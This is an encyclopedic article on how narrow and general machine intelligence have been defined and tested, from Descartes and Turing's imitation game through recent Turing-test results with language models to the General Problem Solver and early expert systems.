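# Narrow and General Intelligence in Machines: The Criteria and How They Have Shifted

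## What narrow and general, mechanical and intelligent mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), a narrow system is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, that its makers built or trained it to do. A general system is competent across many different kinds of task. The usual example of a narrow system is a chess program, and the usual example of a general one is a human being. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that dates from 1997, means a machine with general intelligence, usually at the human level or above. Nobody has settled how many kinds of task a general system must handle, or how unfamiliar those tasks must be. Philosophers, mathematicians, engineers and lawyers have proposed answers over almost four centuries, and observers have often revised the answers after a machine satisfied them. As a result, the same machine can meet some definitions and fail others.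 In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser wrote in September 2026 that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

The contrast between mechanical and intelligent behaviour concerns whether what a machine does counts as thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level, and it treats the breadth of a thing's thinking as a further question about how varied its thoughts are. Answering one question does not settle the others. Someone may believe that an insect thinks, although it can do very little, and also that a machine could hold a conversation, fill in a tax return and prove a theorem without thinking. People care whether machines think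 partly because moral and legal standing, in European and other traditions, depends on inward states as well as outward deeds. Engineers often set the question aside. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by ability, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hold that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its effects.

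The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms weak AI and strong AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), and many writers now confuse them with narrow and general. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. Neither claim concerns the range of tasks a machine can perform. Searle accepted weak AI and rejected strong AI, arguing that a programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "namely, exactly nothing". In Searle's view, brains are machines that think, and an artefact with the same causal powers would think too, but running a program is not enough to give it those powers.

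The Encyclopedia entry stays close to Searle's usage, applying "weak AI" to the view that machines can act intelligently and "strong AI" to the view that such action can be real intelligence. Popular writing has drifted further, often using "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI and "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI. A programmed computer that could do everything a person does while understanding nothing would be strong AI in the popular sense, but a counterexample to the thesis Searle calls strong AI.

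### Breadth, level and learning efficiency

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Level is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. In Musser's example, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

Breadth and level of performance are separate ideas, but measuring breadth requires choosing a level first. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance, so the range shrinks as the target rises. In September 2023 they judged that the leading chatbots matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple programming, but were nearer to an unskilled person on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Such a chatbot is fairly narrow if the target is a skilled adult's performance, but broad if the target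 is an unskilled person's. Breadth also comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues' DeepMind scheme for dividing systems only into narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality.

A machine's level depends on the human comparator, the person or group it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would exclude people who aren't fluent in it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of that sample would be beginners at a specialised task, so a machine with the same score would rank much higher among them than among skilled adults.

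Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill. A high level of skill does not show that a system learns efficiently. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by building their own knowledge into the program or supplying more training data. Skill gained this way does not carry over to the next task. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats this as a mark of narrowness. If the context or specification changes slightly, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to restore its performance. On this view, the ability to learn is part of what "general" means. Morris and colleagues agree to the extent that they list learning new skills among the things a general system must do.

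Much of the recent argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. To compare models, researchers run them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each model runs inside a harness, which is software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use, such as a web browser or a file of its own earlier notes. A model whose harness lets it take many actions in a row towards a goal is an agent. The score reflects both the model and the harness. Burnell and colleagues still recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. They admit that this has an awkward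 consequence, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Four systems, placed roughly on all three properties, look like this:

| System | Breadth | Level | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None; it does not learn |
| Chess engine, such as Stockfish | Chess | Above every human player | Very low; programmers and huge numbers of chess positions supply the skill |
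| Early language model, such as ChatGPT in 2023 | Many kinds of task in text | Near an unskilled person at most tasks, near a skilled adult at a few | Low in training, which takes vast amounts of text; higher for small tasks that a user explains with examples |
| Language-model agent of late 2026 | Many kinds of work that people do at a computer | Uneven: above experts at some tasks, below a typical adult at others | Low in training; higher from instructions and notes during a task; weak over long periods |

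Morris and colleagues put Stockfish on their top level, "Superhuman", and calculator software on their bottom level, "No AI". Performance cannot explain the difference, because both programs outperform every human at their one task. The "No AI" label seems to rest on a judgement that arithmetic by machine does not count as intelligence, which brings the mechanical/intelligent distinction back into a scheme designed to do without it.

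The entries for learning efficiency are the most open to dispute, because they depend on what one counts as experience. A language model learns extremely slowly if all its training data counts, but quickly if only the handful of examples in a user's request does. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, criticizes current models for the slow learning and says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole Internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig cited the ability to learn from a few examples when they argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. There is less disagreement about learning over weeks or months. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists long-horizon continual learning among the things that AI systems cannot yet do, and suggests that a lack of good benchmarks may be part of the reason.

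### Criterion, test and threshold

A claim that a machine has reached general intelligence usually contains a criterion, a test and a threshold, though people seldom state them separately. The criterion is the property that is supposed to matter, the test is the procedure for detecting it, and the threshold is the score that counts as having it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a benchmark for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from grade-school mathematics, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. GSM8K doesn't include a threshold, so somebody has to declare that a score of, say, 90% amounts to being able to reason. Whether that is reasonable depends on what psychologists call construct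 validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The criterion is therefore often in doubt before anyone has run a test. Thresholds are uncertain too, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, though they guess that it is very high and probably below 100%.

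When people complain that someone has "moved the goalposts", they may mean a change in the criterion, the test or the threshold. Suppose a school board wants to know whether a tutoring program can teach. The ability to teach is the criterion. The test is an hour's lesson on fractions followed by a paper of twenty questions, and the threshold is an average of fourteen right answers. The pupils average fifteen. The treasurer then says the pass mark should have been eighteen, which changes the threshold. The head teacher would keep the pass mark but wants the lessons to last a term and include essay writing, which changes the test. A parent objects that a good tutor notices when a child is unhappy, which changes the criterion. The mathematics teacher changes none of them, but has found all twenty questions in a workbook that the program used for the lesson, and concludes that fifteen right answers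 are poor evidence of teaching.

The program's makers could accuse all four of moving the goalposts. The charge is weakest against the mathematics teacher, who has learned something about the test that the board did not know when it chose the pass mark. The teacher would presumably make the same objection to a human tutor who had drilled the class on the paper. The head teacher may have thought of a better test for the original criterion, while the treasurer has so far given no reason.

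The standard for judging a machine can also become easier to meet. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) gives the example of machine translation. In the early days of AI, researchers compared translation programs with human translators and measured how far the programs' accuracy fell short of 100%. The main customers were intelligence services, for whom a bad translation could mean a political crisis. By 2017, the main use was reading foreign web pages, where any translation that conveyed the gist was welcome, so people in effect measured success upwards from 0%. Few researchers seem to have noticed that the standard had dropped as the stakes fell.

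Chess is the best-known case in the other direction, and the most cited example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chollet defends the critics with an argument like the mathematics teacher's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, which is evidence that they can learn other things. A chess program gets its skill from its programmers, so playing equally well is not evidence that it can learn other things. This is a good reason to change one's mind about chess, but the argument does not show that the critics of the time had that reason.

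One remedy is to examine a test before any machine has passed it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a benchmark fails if a system could pass it without having the mechanism the benchmark targets. Taken literally, this rule would exclude nearly every benchmark, since a system with enough prepared answers could pass any fixed list of questions. How much this matters in practice depends on how likely the machine is to have those answers stored.

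### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A language model has quite likely been trained on the answers to the tests it is given. Its training data include a large part of the public Internet, where many benchmarks and old exam papers are available with their answers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that tests such as the bar exam for lawyers do not distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability.

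A system can also rely on regularities that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test of only pasture photographs would not expose this. Bean and colleagues describe a similar risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

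Programs can give the same correct answer using different methods, and the answer alone does not show which method a program used. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) uses a puzzle, for a related purpose, that illustrates this. If a chessboard loses two diagonally opposite corners, 31 dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. One program might establish this by trying every arrangement. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A third might have stored the answer "no" from a web page. On a larger board, the first program has to start its search again, whereas the second can answer at once. If one black and one white square are removed instead, the stored "no" is wrong, because dominoes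 can then cover the board.

Roitblat concludes that nobody can infer from a success how the machine achieved it, since a method that works only for that test and a general method produce the same result. This is logically correct, but inconclusive evidence can still be useful. The altered puzzle gives better evidence than the original because fewer test-specific methods can solve it. For the same reason, success on unfamiliar tasks counts for more than success on tasks that resemble the training data, and Burnell and colleagues want systems tested on private questions, with an independent party auditing both the questions and the results.

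Keeping the test questions private is not enough if the developers know what kind of question to expect, so Chollet asks for tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. His example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, knew the form of the puzzles in advance and wrote a method for solving them into the program, so Chollet credits Evans rather than the program with passing the test.

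## Descartes, Turing and Shannon on telling thought from mechanism, 1637–1952

### Descartes's two tests

Chollet's complaint about ANALOGY, that its author had fitted the program in advance to one kind of puzzle, resembles an argument that the French philosopher René Descartes made in *Discourse on the method* in 1637. Descartes described the bodies of animals and people as machines made by God, far better arranged than any that people build. He thought animals were only machines, but people also had a rational soul. He argued that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but that a machine that looked and acted as much like a person as possible would still fail two tests.

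One of Descartes's tests is of language. He could easily imagine a machine that utters words, and even one that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever people say in its presence. The test sets a low human standard, since Descartes held that even the least intelligent people can do this.

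Descartes's other test is one of range. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, he argued, but it would fail at others. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". A machine that could cope with everything in life would need an enormous number of arrangements, and Descartes thought that fitting them all into one machine was "morally impossible", which at the time meant impossible for all practical purposes.

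The range test already treats breadth as the mark of intelligence, so outstanding skill at one thing does not count. Descartes observed that many animals do certain things better than people but show no skill at all at others. He argued that if their skill came from reason, they would have more reason than any person and would surpass people at everything. He concluded that it must come from how nature has arranged their organs, just as a clock made of wheels and weights keeps better time than a person can. This argument assumes that reason improves everything its owner does, which is too strong even for people, since a brilliant mathematician may be a terrible cook. The range test needs only the weaker assumption that a reasoning being can cope with most situations.

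The weaker premise is that each kind of action needs its own piece of machinery. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained why this is false of digital computers. With enough storage and speed and a suitable program, one digital computer can mimic any machine that moves by jumps from one definite state to another, so nobody has to build a new machine for each task. Turing thought people believed otherwise because they had seen thousands of machines, each designed for a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and assumed all machines were like this. He attributed the limitation to small storage, and wrote that saying a machine cannot behave in many different ways is just a way of saying that it cannot store much.

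This answers Descartes only as far as hardware goes because, as Turing acknowledged, somebody still has to program the computer afresh for each machine it is to mimic. A follower of Descartes could reply that the particular arrangements are now in the programs instead of the organs, and that the ability to reason belongs to whoever writes the programs.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

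Ada Lovelace had made a similar point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform (quoted in Diane Proudfoot, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, 2020). In the 1940s, when newspapers often wrote about "electronic brains", the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said much the same about the new machines.

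Turing replied that Lovelace's lack of evidence that a machine could originate anything did not show that no machine could. If any digital computer can originate something, he argued, the Analytical Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed, because it was a universal machine. To the complaint that machines never do anything really new, he answered that people cannot be certain their own original work did not come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles.

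He also took up the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He expected critics to say that such surprises reflected no credit on the machine, which is a fair objection. But he also traced the claim to the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. This is probably his best reply, because it grants what Lovelace said, and a programmer can still know every order in a program without knowing what the program will do.

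Turing's most ambitious answer was a machine that learns. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it is odd to insist that the machine does only what somebody knew how to order it to do. According to Proudfoot, Turing went further in 1951. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Strangely, this implies that the same machine would be less original if its programmer had more foresight. Turing seems to have been willing to accept this because he had already accepted a similar consequence for intelligence.

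### Chess and the effect of knowing the rules

Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, describes intelligence in its final section as an "emotional concept". Proudfoot reprints the passage in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* and says most writers on Turing overlook it. Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing whose actions we can account for and foresee, or in one that appears to act without much of a plan. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

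Turing then described an experiment with three men, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", which means he follows written rules to work out moves with pencil and paper, as a computer would. Hardly any electronic computers existed in 1948. C sits in a separate room and plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with the moves communicated between the rooms. Turing wrote that C may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing, and that he had done a rougher version of the experiment. The experiment illustrates the preceding passage because B and C see the same moves, but only B can see the rules that produce the machine's play.

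Turing made the point again in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. He said that as soon as one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. This resembles the AI effect, but in Turing's account people stop seeing intelligence because they understand how the thing works, and he applied this to brains as well as machines. On this view, people could continue to consider a machine intelligent if nobody understood it, however common such machines became.

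Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, expected chess to force people to decide whether machines can think. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed why a machine could not calculate the whole game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly a thousand variations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. At one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move. A dictionary listing the right move for every position was equally impractical because it would need about 10^43 entries.

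Shannon therefore proposed that the machine look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches. His sample formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The score is the machine's total minus the opponent's. For each of its possible moves, the machine finds the reply that would leave it with the lowest score, then plays the move whose lowest score is highest. To look further ahead, it continues in the same way, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

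People generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking. Shannon wrote that if a machine played well, we would have to either accept that thinking can be mechanised or "further restrict" what we mean by "thinking". The word "further" suggests he believed people had already restricted its meaning.

Shannon's dilemma leaves out a third response. People can keep their concept of thinking but stop treating good chess as evidence of it, which changes the test and not the criterion. Descartes would not have needed to change even the test, because he never took excellence at one activity as a sign of reason. He would have seen a chess machine as a mechanism like a clock. Turing's 1948 remarks suggest why many people would still feel that they were narrowing the concept. A machine seems less intelligent to someone who has found out its rules, and Shannon's method can be explained on a page.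 IBM's Deep Blue, which used a descendant of that method, brought the dilemma to public attention when it beat the world champion in 1997.

Shannon hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for harder problems, such as translation, logical deduction and orchestrating a melody. He also recalled Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a touring chess automaton must have a person inside it, since it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. Poe was right about the hidden person, but Shannon pointed out that his argument was bad, because a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to build than one that always wins.

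### The imitation game

A chess player who has to detect a machine can do it only through chess. In 1950 Turing removed this restriction. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Would the interrogator "decide wrongly as often" as before? He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?". (Scholars dispute whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or simply a human being. Most follow the second version, partly because Turing later gives the other part to a man.)

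The interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and after about thirty seconds gives the sum as 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error at that point, but later in the paper he says that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

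Turing's game tests breadth because the interrogator can choose any subject. Turing wrote that question and answer seems suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and a programmer who does not know which field will come up cannot rely on a method that works for only one. The game thus combines Descartes's two tests by using conversation to check range. It covers only what people can show in typed words, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. However, if the interrogator keeps to one subject, the game tests only that subject.

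Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, points out that this figure is separate from Turing's criterion, which compares the machine with the man in the original game. Readers often mistake the figure for the pass mark. In the same paragraph, Turing predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

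### Three readings of Turing

Philosophers disagree about what Turing thought a good performance in the game would prove. On the most common reading, he was defining thinking operationally, as behaving in the game the way a thinking person would. The 1950 paper offers some support for this reading, since in it Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", replaces it with a question about the game, and refers to the game as "our criterion" for thinking.

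In a 1952 broadcast, Turing said that he did not want to define thinking and that, if pressed, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head. He had conceded in 1950 that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could think and still lose the game, so success in the game cannot be the definition of thinking.

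The philosopher James Moor read Turing's imitation game as a source of inductive evidence. We conclude that other people think because this explains how they act, and a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us similar grounds. Turing's answer to Jefferson fits this reading. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied with an imaginary oral examination, in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the witness's sonnet, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. Turing wrote that examiners use such questions to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion", so he was treating the answers as evidence of understanding. On Moor's reading, later failures can overturn a pass, and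 we need not call a machine intelligent if it only looks up stored replies, like the one Ned Block imagined in 1981.

Proudfoot objects that Turing was not interested in what lay behind the answers. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that the judge is not allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. But a judge who may not look inside the machine could still be using its answers to find out about what is inside.

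Proudfoot's own reading starts from the "emotional concept" of 1948. She takes Turing to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as many philosophers believe colour is. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restriction on topics. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes machines that would need impossibly large stores of ready-made answers. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, adds that intelligence is not just a matter of the observer's opinion, because the observer and the conditions must be of the right sort and the machine's own properties also count.

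The design of the game is her best evidence. Turing proposed to measure how often the interrogator goes wrong. Somebody who cared only about behaviour could have set the machine a series of tasks, without deception or a human rival. But the 1948 passage is mostly about when people *regard* a thing as intelligent, and a person who is tempted to "imagine" intelligence may be imagining something that isn't there. The passage could be psychology rather than a theory of what intelligence is. However, in the same report Turing calls the idea of intelligence itself "emotional rather than mathematical", which is harder to read as psychology alone.

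These readings differ on whether learning how a successful machine works should change the verdict that it is intelligent. The verdict stands if Turing was offering an operational definition, but if he was offering evidence, the discovery may be a good reason to withdraw it. On Proudfoot's reading, someone who has learned the rules may well stop seeing intelligence in the machine, but their response no longer counts because they are no longer an average interrogator.

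### How the game came out

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the first experiment in which a machine passed the three-party game. They released the results in 2025 and have since added a longer version. The first round of the study had 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as interrogator and witness. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

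Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models a persona prompt, which told them to respond as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information about the game and recent news. The baselines were the older language model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. A program wins a game when the interrogator picks it as the human.

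| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its five-minute games, significantly more often than they picked the real person. A model passed if interrogators did no better than chance. Random guessing would also give a score of 50%, so Jones and Bergen needed evidence that the interrogators were trying, which ELIZA's low score provided.

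Turing's criterion compares the machine's results with those from a man-and-woman game, which this study did not include. Chance is probably a stricter standard, because interrogators can presumably tell men from women at least slightly better than by guessing. His prediction of 70% is much easier to meet, since it requires the machine to win only 30% of its games. In the five-minute study, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both did that without any persona, winning 36% and 38% overall, while ELIZA fell short at 23%.

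People have also often mistaken programs for humans in other versions of the game. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a program, they identified it correctly in only 60% of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a program passed a three-party test in Finnish, which 36 people completed.

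Jones and Bergen do not treat the pass as decisive evidence of intelligence. The persona is one complication, although they argue that it does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and ELIZA's behaviour also came from its author. The persona is a bigger problem for the operational reading. If thinking means doing well in the game, GPT-4.5 thinks when told to use slang and may not think otherwise. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take.

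The interrogators' questions are a more serious limitation. Interrogators were free to test the witnesses on almost any field, but they made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. Language models may well have broad abilities, but the interrogators' verdicts are weak evidence of this, which fits the older criticism, repeated in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), that the test is a limited proxy for general intelligence.

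Ignorance was also among the more reliable signs of a human being, as when a witness did not know "something that any AI should know", so the interrogators were not looking for the more intelligent witness. Some chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Poe had expected a machine to reveal itself by never losing, and Turing had expected it to need deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. By 2025 a language model had to hide how much it knew about nearly everything. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human being. This is awkward for Proudfoot's reading as well, since her formula depends on a machine's appearing intelligent, and these interrogators sometimes voted against a witness because it seemed intelligent.

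## General problem solvers, expert systems and game champions, 1957–2017

### The General Problem Solver

Turing had explained why one computer can do the work of many special-purpose machines, as long as somebody writes a new program for each job. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a single program that would do many of those jobs. To give GPS a problem, a researcher describes a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators (the permitted ways of changing one state into another). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program also needs a procedure for detecting differences between states and a table listing, for each kind of difference, the operators that might reduce it.

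GPS then uses means–ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the operator does not fit the current state, GPS sets a new goal of changing the state until it does. Goals can therefore be nested several layers deep.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the final steps of a small logic exercise that illustrates the method. GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements. The operators are rules for rewriting an expression without changing its meaning.

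1. R is on the wrong side. For differences of order, the table offers a rule that swaps the two parts of an "and" or an "or". The result is "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The right-hand parts now match, but the left-hand part has an "if" where the goal has an "or". GPS tries a rule that exchanges "and" for "or", which does not fit an "if" expression. Making it fit would mean getting rid of the "if", and that is no easier than the goal GPS is already working on, so it drops the idea.
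3. A different rule rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R", which is identical to the goal, and GPS stops.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, credits GPS as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from the subject matter of the problem.

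In their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, George Ernst and Newell examined how far the separation went. They gave GPS eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, parsing a sentence, measuring water with two jugs and continuing a series of letters. The range was wide for a program of the 1960s, but the problems were simple, and a person had to encode each kind by hand. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Before GPS could start, someone had to define a state as the number of each group on each bank and the position of the boat, an operator as a boat trip, and the differences to reduce as the people still on the wrong side. With the puzzle encoded this way, only a few moves are available at any point.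 Part of the credit for solving it therefore belongs to the person who encoded it, much as Chollet gave Evans the credit for ANALOGY. But Evans's method worked for only one kind of puzzle, whereas Ernst and Newell used the same solver for all eleven kinds of task.

GPS was weak at each task because it was built to handle many. James Slagle's 1961 program SAINT, which did only symbolic integration, solved 84 of 86 test problems, most of them from university calculus exams, while GPS managed only simple integrals. Newell gave a general explanation in 1969, which Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg quoted two years later in *On Generality and Problem Solving*. He argued that each extra condition in a problem gives a method more to exploit, so a method that must work without that condition has less to use.

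McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the deeper fault of the General Problem Solver was that most problems do not consist of turning one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve problems is hard to write as rules for transforming expressions.

### "General intelligent action"

Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, and can combine them into larger expressions. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also stand for a process that the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to this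 definition.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that anything capable of "general intelligent action" must be such a system, and that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show it. They meant action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Descartes's test of range demands something similar, but Newell and Simon expected the right kind of machine to pass.

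The definition gives a criterion for recognising a general machine, but no test or threshold. It does not specify which real situations to try, or how slow a system may be. The hypothesis's claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence is also easier to refute than its claim that they are sufficient. A single generally intelligent thing that turned out on analysis not to be a symbol system would refute the claim of necessity. The claim of sufficiency is only that a large enough symbol system *can* be organised to show general intelligence, so the failure of GPS, or of any other program, does not refute it.

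Newell and Simon also explained why narrow tasks are a poor test of intelligence. They measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite variations and difficulties in its surroundings. When a task is limited in scope, the system's designers can foresee all the variations, so success doesn't show how the system would handle variations they hadn't foreseen.

### Expert systems

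While Newell and Simon were defending generality in principle, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum had concluded that aiming for it was a bad way to build useful programs. In 1965 he and his colleagues at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that infers how the atoms in a molecule are connected from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer produces the spectrum by breaking up a sample's molecules with an electron beam and recording the masses of the fragments and how many there are of each.

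Their first design was general. One part of the program, the Structure Generator, listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms. Another, the Predictor, worked out what spectrum each arrangement would produce and compared it with the real one. The 22 atoms of the amino acid leucine can form about 10,000 structures, of which 3,275 are chemically plausible. A crude theory of how molecules break up reduced these to 288 candidates. The Predictor excluded 277 of them and ranked the correct structure joint second. The method failed for larger molecules because the generator produced too many candidates and each took too long to test.

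The researchers tried consulting the Predictor at every step as the generator built a molecule. This also failed, because the Predictor was slow and its theory worked best at the ends of a molecule, while the generator started from the middle. They had much more success with specialised rules from chemists for particular families of molecules. For one family, the amines, they estimated that the specialised methods ran up to thirty thousand times faster than the most general ones.

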